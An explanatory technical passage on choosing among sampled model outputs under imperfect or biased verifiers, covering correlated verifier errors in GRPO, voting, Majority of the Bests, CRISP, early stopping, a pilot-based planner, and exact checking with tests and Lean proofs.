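GRPO compares several traces partly so that one mistaken verdict has little influence. This works best if the errors within a group are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight traces by Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors in the same group. The formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges gives

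$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7.$$

Eight traces therefore average out the checker's errors only about as well as 1.7 independent ones would, and 64 traces only about as well as 1.9. If the checker errs on 10% of traces overall, the share of errors in a group of eight would typically vary by 23 percentage points with this correlation, compared with 11 points if the errors were independent. Many groups contain no errors, and a few contain mostly errors.

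One cause of the correlation may be that traces of the same problem tend to give the answer in the same form. It was near zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. But Xin warns that differences in difficulty between problems could produce some of the correlation, even if errors on any given problem were independent. Xin also calculated the correlation from the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, without human labels, so it may partly reflect how the generator's successes and failures cluster.

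Xin also did not train a model, and correlated errors are not necessarily worse for training. If a checker rejects all eight traces in a group because of a shared format, the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from that group, correct or incorrect. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing the results of whole groups 10% of the time gave a best score of 0.891, compared with 0.864 when they reversed the results of individual traces at the same rate. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, so accurate groups on later passes could offset a misleading one. A checker that always misgrades a certain kind of answer repeats the error on every pass, so longer training does not average it out.

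## Which ways of selecting lose least to a biased verifier?

Developers can pick a verifier from another model family, retrain the existing one with a method such as PRISM, correct its scores for length, or set a separate threshold for each generator. If they can't change the verifier, they can change how the system uses its scores. No single rule is best everywhere, but exact checks are the most reliable where they exist. Where they don't, agreement among traces helps if correct answers are fairly common, but finding rare correct answers requires an accurate verifier.

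### Voting among accepted traces

The ceiling in the success formula applies to a system that submits a random accepted trace. A vote among the accepted traces can exceed it, but only if the verifier does not mistakenly accept too many traces with the same wrong answer.

Suppose a generator solves a problem 5% of the time and gives each of five wrong answers 19% of the time. Two verifiers both accept 90% of correct traces and 20% of wrong ones. The first makes random errors, while the second always accepts wrong answer A and always rejects the other four.

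| Answer | Traces per 100 | Accepted, random errors | Accepted, biased verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answer A | 19 | 3.8 | 19 |
| Each of the other four | 19 | 3.8 | 0 |

Submitting a random accepted trace succeeds at most 19% of the time with either verifier. With enough samples (thousands, in this example), a vote among accepted traces is almost always right with the first verifier and almost always wrong with the second. Voting therefore removes the harm from random errors but increases the harm from this bias, because a random pick would at least sometimes be right.

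### Majority of the Bests

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, extend this idea to verifiers that give scores. They found that best-of-n is often unreliable even on problems where its most likely choice is correct. With Qwen2.5-3B as the generator, best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time on about 175 of 500 mathematics questions. Their method estimates the most likely choice from a single batch of traces:

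1. Generate N traces and score them.
2. Draw m of them at random, allowing repeats, and record the answer of the top-scored one.
3. Repeat the draw many times and submit the answer that wins most often.

The redrawing adds almost no cost because it needs no new text or scores. A formula can even replace it. If a trace has the *k*-th lowest score, its chance of winning a draw is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m.$$

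In the first section's example, three traces ended in the correct answer, 42, with scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and two ended in 36, with scores of 0.93 and 0.40.

| Traces per draw (m) | Draws won by 42 | Draws won by 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equivalent to a majority vote) | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |

A larger m gives the scores more influence. If m equals N, the top-scored trace is selected in at least 63% of the draws, so the method gives the same answer as best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore keep m well below N. Setting m to the square root of N worked about as well as choosing it separately for each problem.

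The formula uses only the order of the scores, so a trace with a hugely inflated score has no more influence than one that narrowly comes first. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500 with 128 traces per problem. The generators date from 2024, and ArmoRM and GRM are outcome reward models.

| Generator and reward model | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Score-weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
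|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ArmoRM | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRM | 56.7 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 55.0 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

Across five benchmarks, the method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of generator, reward model and benchmark. On MATH-500, its average lead was 6.6 percentage points over best-of-n but only 1.4 over the older score-weighted vote, so most of the gain over best-of-n came from taking agreement between answers into account, which the older vote also does.

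The score-weighted vote is less dependable, though. On CommonsenseQA, with Qwen2.5-3B and GRM, it scored 54.9%, compared with 76.2% for a majority vote and 77.4% for Majority of the Bests. This may be because raw reward scores can be negative, and a trace with a negative score counts against its own answer. Rescaling the scores to positive numbers would avoid this.

Majority of the Bests fails when the answer that best-of-n is most likely to choose is wrong. Best-of-n still succeeds occasionally on such problems, whereas Rakhsha and colleagues' method gives the same wrong answer almost every time. Their method can also choose a wrong answer despite an accurate verifier when correct traces are rare. If only two of 128 traces are correct and they have the two highest scores, best-of-n submits the right answer. But with m set to 11, roughly the square root of 128, that answer wins only 16% of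 the draws and loses to any wrong answer that wins more. If the eight highest-scoring traces were all correct, the method would be guaranteed to succeed.

### Grouping answers and sampling again

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called CRISP, which combines a score-weighted vote with further sampling. The generator writes a batch of complete solutions. The system groups them by final answer and adds up the rescaled scores in each group. It then takes the opening steps of high-scoring solutions from the leading groups and has the generator complete them in new ways. If all the solutions agree, the system stops and submits their answer, which avoids using the reward model on easy problems.

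The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 with the Skywork reward models that Li and colleagues used in their study of difficulty.

| Generator and reward model | Majority vote | Best-of-n | Score-weighted vote | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, outcome | 64 | 65 | 67 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, process | 64 | 61 | 60 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, outcome | 57 | 47 | 53 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, process | 57 | 62 | 62 | 67 |

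Comparing best-of-n with the score-weighted vote shows the effect of grouping alone. Grouping helped with the outcome reward model but made almost no difference with the process reward model, so CRISP's large gains with the process reward model must come mainly from the later rounds.

Those rounds can also do harm. With Llama-3.1-8B and the outcome reward model, CRISP scored eight points below a majority vote and four below the score-weighted vote. The reward model had probably favoured flawed solutions, whose opening steps then shaped the next batch. On MATH, CRISP used about as many tokens as best-of-n but took 91 seconds instead of 59. On GSM8K, it used 45% fewer tokens but again took longer.

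### When correct answers are in the minority

In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) separates problems where voting should work from those where it should fail. The generator was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small 2025 model. Korman trained a second copy to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from a problem and its answer. As a verifier, this "inverse model" scores a trace by the probability it assigns to the reasoning, given the answer the trace reached.

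The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, in which the generator must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The generator wrote 32 traces per problem, and the comparison covers only problems with both right and wrong traces. The table shows how often, in percent, each method selected a right answer.

| Problems | Number | Inverse model | Majority vote | Random trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
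| Countdown, correct minority | 1,387 | 92.9 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| Countdown, correct majority | 2,096 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K, correct minority | 141 | 38.3 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| GSM8K, correct majority | 331 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 84.8 |

On the GSM8K problems where correct traces were a minority, voting did slightly worse than picking a trace at random. Voting can still select the correct answer on such problems if the wrong traces are split among different answers, because the correct answer only has to be the most common one. This probably explains why voting did better than random selection on Countdown.

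Over all the GSM8K problems, the inverse model and the vote were nearly tied, at 76.5% and 75.4%. The inverse model solved about 27 more problems than the vote where correct traces were a minority, and about 23 fewer where they were a majority. Using the inverse model for the first group and the vote for the second could combine both advantages, but you can't tell from the votes alone whether the most common answer is right.

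### Stopping early

Another option is to keep choosing the top-scored trace but draw fewer traces. Yano and colleagues propose a rule for this that needs no labels. After at least 32 samples, it fits two bell curves to a problem's scores and treats the group with the higher mean as correct. If the lower group has the wider spread, the rule calculates the turnover point *n\** and stops sampling once it reaches that number.

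The stopping rule described earlier saved about a fifth to a third of the samples but barely changed average accuracy. One reason is that *n\** can come long after the best stopping point. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3, the rule would stop at about 259 samples, but best-of-n did best at roughly 15 when half the traces were correct.

The rule also assumes that the higher-scoring group is the correct one, which is false whenever wrong answers score higher on average. This was true of 11% of the cases that Yano and colleagues scored. The consequence depends on which group has the wider spread:

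- If wrong answers have both the higher mean and the wider spread, the rule never stops early. The system behaves like ordinary best-of-n, whose accuracy falls as it samples more. This happened in nearly 10% of cases.
- If correct answers have the wider spread, the rule may stop before their upper tail can overtake the wrong ones. This happened in 1.4% of cases.

So the false assumption seldom makes the result worse than best-of-n, but it leaves the system unprotected on the problems where the verifier is least accurate. The fit can also fail because the groups of scores it finds may correspond to two styles of solution, or to convincing mistakes and obvious ones, instead of right and wrong answers.

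Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only if the two means are at least 1.0 apart. This cuts the share of cases where stopping could do harm from 1.4% to 0.4%, but also cuts the share where it could help from 71% to 57%. Reward models use different scales, so the same cut-off would be much stricter for RM-RB2 than for Skywork's Llama-based model.

A system can also stop at the first trace that scores above a threshold. Korman found that this method, with his inverse model, reached 96.2% on Countdown after about four traces on average, compared with 96.9% for choosing the best of all 32. The method depends on the verifier being reliable near the threshold, because a wrong trace that scores above it ends the search.

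Stopping at the first acceptance doesn't reduce accuracy if the system would otherwise submit a random accepted trace, because more samples can't raise its precision on that problem. In simulations based on CodeContests, Iyengar found that stopping early saved 5–25% of the computing budget. Using the saved compute on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

### Discounting high scores

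Voting on final answers doesn't work for most proofs and long programs. A system can instead trust the highest scores less, which researchers call *pessimism*. This would help with the earlier judge whose "excellent" grade was less reliable than its "good" grade. With 64 samples, treating the two grades alike raised success from 50% to 82%.

The same caution lowers the success rate if the top grade is reliable. Suppose the judge gave "excellent" to only 0.5% of wrong traces instead of 10%, graded the other 9.5% "poor", and was otherwise unchanged. Best-of-64 would then succeed about 95% of the time and the cautious rule about 90%. A designer therefore needs to know something about the verifier's errors before deciding how much to discount its grades.

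Yano and colleagues briefly summarise three recent papers that approach this choice differently. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues analyse a trade-off between the benefit of more samples and the damage from reward-model errors. Balancing the two requires some estimate of how large those errors are.

HedgeTune (Khalaf et al., 2025) tunes its settings for each dataset on validation data, so it needs examples of known quality that resemble the problems people will use the system on.

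*Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), adjusts the selection rule according to how common very high scores are. When they are rare (a light upper tail), the method can rely on the top score. When they are common (a heavy upper tail), it adds a penalty that limits how far high scores can move the selection away from what the generator normally writes. The method therefore requires an estimate of how heavy the tail is, which is hard to obtain because few traces have extreme scores.

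Which traces dominate the tail may also matter more than how heavy it is. Yano and colleagues show that best-of-n can keep improving with a heavy tail if most of the traces in it are correct. A pessimistic rule would then discount the scores that identify right answers. Distinguishing this case from one where mistakes dominate the tail requires labels, or at least a reliable assumption about which traces are correct.

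### Measuring first

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, gets this information from a small labelled pilot trial. The generators typically write 8 to 64 solutions for each task, and the system records which solutions are correct and how the verifier judged them. It then estimates how difficulty and verifier errors vary between tasks, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how often judges make the same mistakes. From these estimates it predicts the success of each combination of generators, sample size, judge calls and acceptance threshold within the budget, and chooses the best.

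Iyengar fitted the planner on half the tasks of each benchmark and tested it on the other half. *Regret* is how many percentage points worse a choice was than the best option in hindsight. The table gives the average regret for the version of the planner suited to each setting and for some fixed rules.

| Task and verifier | Planner | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.5 | Strongest generator: 12.4 |
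| CodeContests, public tests | 0.6 | Strongest generator: 0.9 |
| MATH-500, language-model judges | 0.06 | One judge call: 0.1; nine calls: 1.7 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | One judge call: 2.6; nine calls: 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, scored patches | 0.3 | Threshold of 0.5: 2.6; no verifier: 3.6 |

The largest difference, on MATH, is partly artificial. A single sample from the strongest generator exceeded the smallest budgets, so this rule produced no answers at those budgets. A sensible developer would have switched to a model that fit the budget. With real verifiers, the planner's advantage over the fixed rules in the table ranged from almost nothing to nearly four points.

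The software results show why a fixed threshold can fail. With a single patch per issue, filtering lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The planner used no filter for one patch, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Submitting the top-scored patch beat every threshold once there were at least two patches, but the planner did not have that option in this experiment.

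The planner also needs a suitable model of the verifier. When it used the same error rates for every software issue, its regret rose from 0.3 to 2.4, nearly as high as that of the fixed threshold. This verifier was more lenient on easy issues, which a single set of error rates can't represent.

The predictions can be far off without affecting the choice, since only the order of the options matters. On CodeContests, the largest prediction error among the options averaged 3 to 9 points, depending on the budget, but regret averaged only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Most of the error was common to all the options, so it cancelled out when the planner compared them.

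Best-of-n success is harder to forecast because it depends on rare, high-scoring mistakes. A pilot with 32 solutions to each of 70 tasks has 2,240 solutions in total, so a mistake that occurs in one of every thousand would appear about twice. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar's method forecast best-of-n success with an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for extending the trend from small samples.

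A pilot also has to resemble the system in use. When Iyengar used small pilots of the oldest SWE-bench systems, every forecasting method badly underestimated how many issues later systems would solve. Verifiers often accept more wrong answers from stronger generators, so a developer who upgrades the generator needs to measure the verifier again.

### Exact checking

Running a program or checking a formal proof avoids many of these biases because length, confident wording and style have no effect on the result. Exact checking also works for some ordinary problems. In Countdown, for example, a short program can confirm that an expression uses the right numbers and equals the target, so a real system would not need a vote or a trained verifier.

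If a checker accepts every right solution and no wrong ones, the success rate equals coverage, the share of tasks for which the generator produces at least one right solution. Coverage can still be low. In Iyengar's CodeContests experiments, wrong programs rarely passed the public tests, but no generator solved most of the tasks. Even with a budget equivalent to 256 samples from an 8-billion-parameter model, only about 15% of the tasks were solved.

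Test suites are rarely exact, because they cover only some inputs. If a fault affects 1% of possible inputs, 100 random tests miss it 37% of the time and 500 miss it less than 1% of the time. But random tests may never include the special case that triggers a fault. A test's expected output can also be wrong if the person or model that wrote it misunderstood the task.

When several programs pass, the system can run them on new inputs and submit one from the largest group with matching outputs. This extends voting to code and can remove programs with unusual faults, but it fails when most of the passing programs share a mistake.

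Proof checkers offer a stronger guarantee. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a small trusted program checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, so a reviewer no longer has to judge whether the argument is valid. The system must still reject proofs that add unapproved axioms or use "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof that Lean accepts with a warning.

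A valid proof may also prove the wrong statement. Suppose the original problem is to show that a number *x* is less than 5 if *x* − 5 is negative. If the formal version makes *x* a natural number, *x* − 5 can never be negative, because Lean rounds negative results of natural-number subtraction up to zero. Any conclusion follows from an impossible condition, so Lean would accept a proof that *x* is 100.

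Sampling can make this worse if the generator also writes the formal statement. A system that tries many versions of the statement and keeps the first one it can prove will favour versions that are easy to prove, including ones with impossible conditions or weaker conclusions. Designers can prevent this by settling on one statement before the proof search begins and having someone compare it with the original problem.
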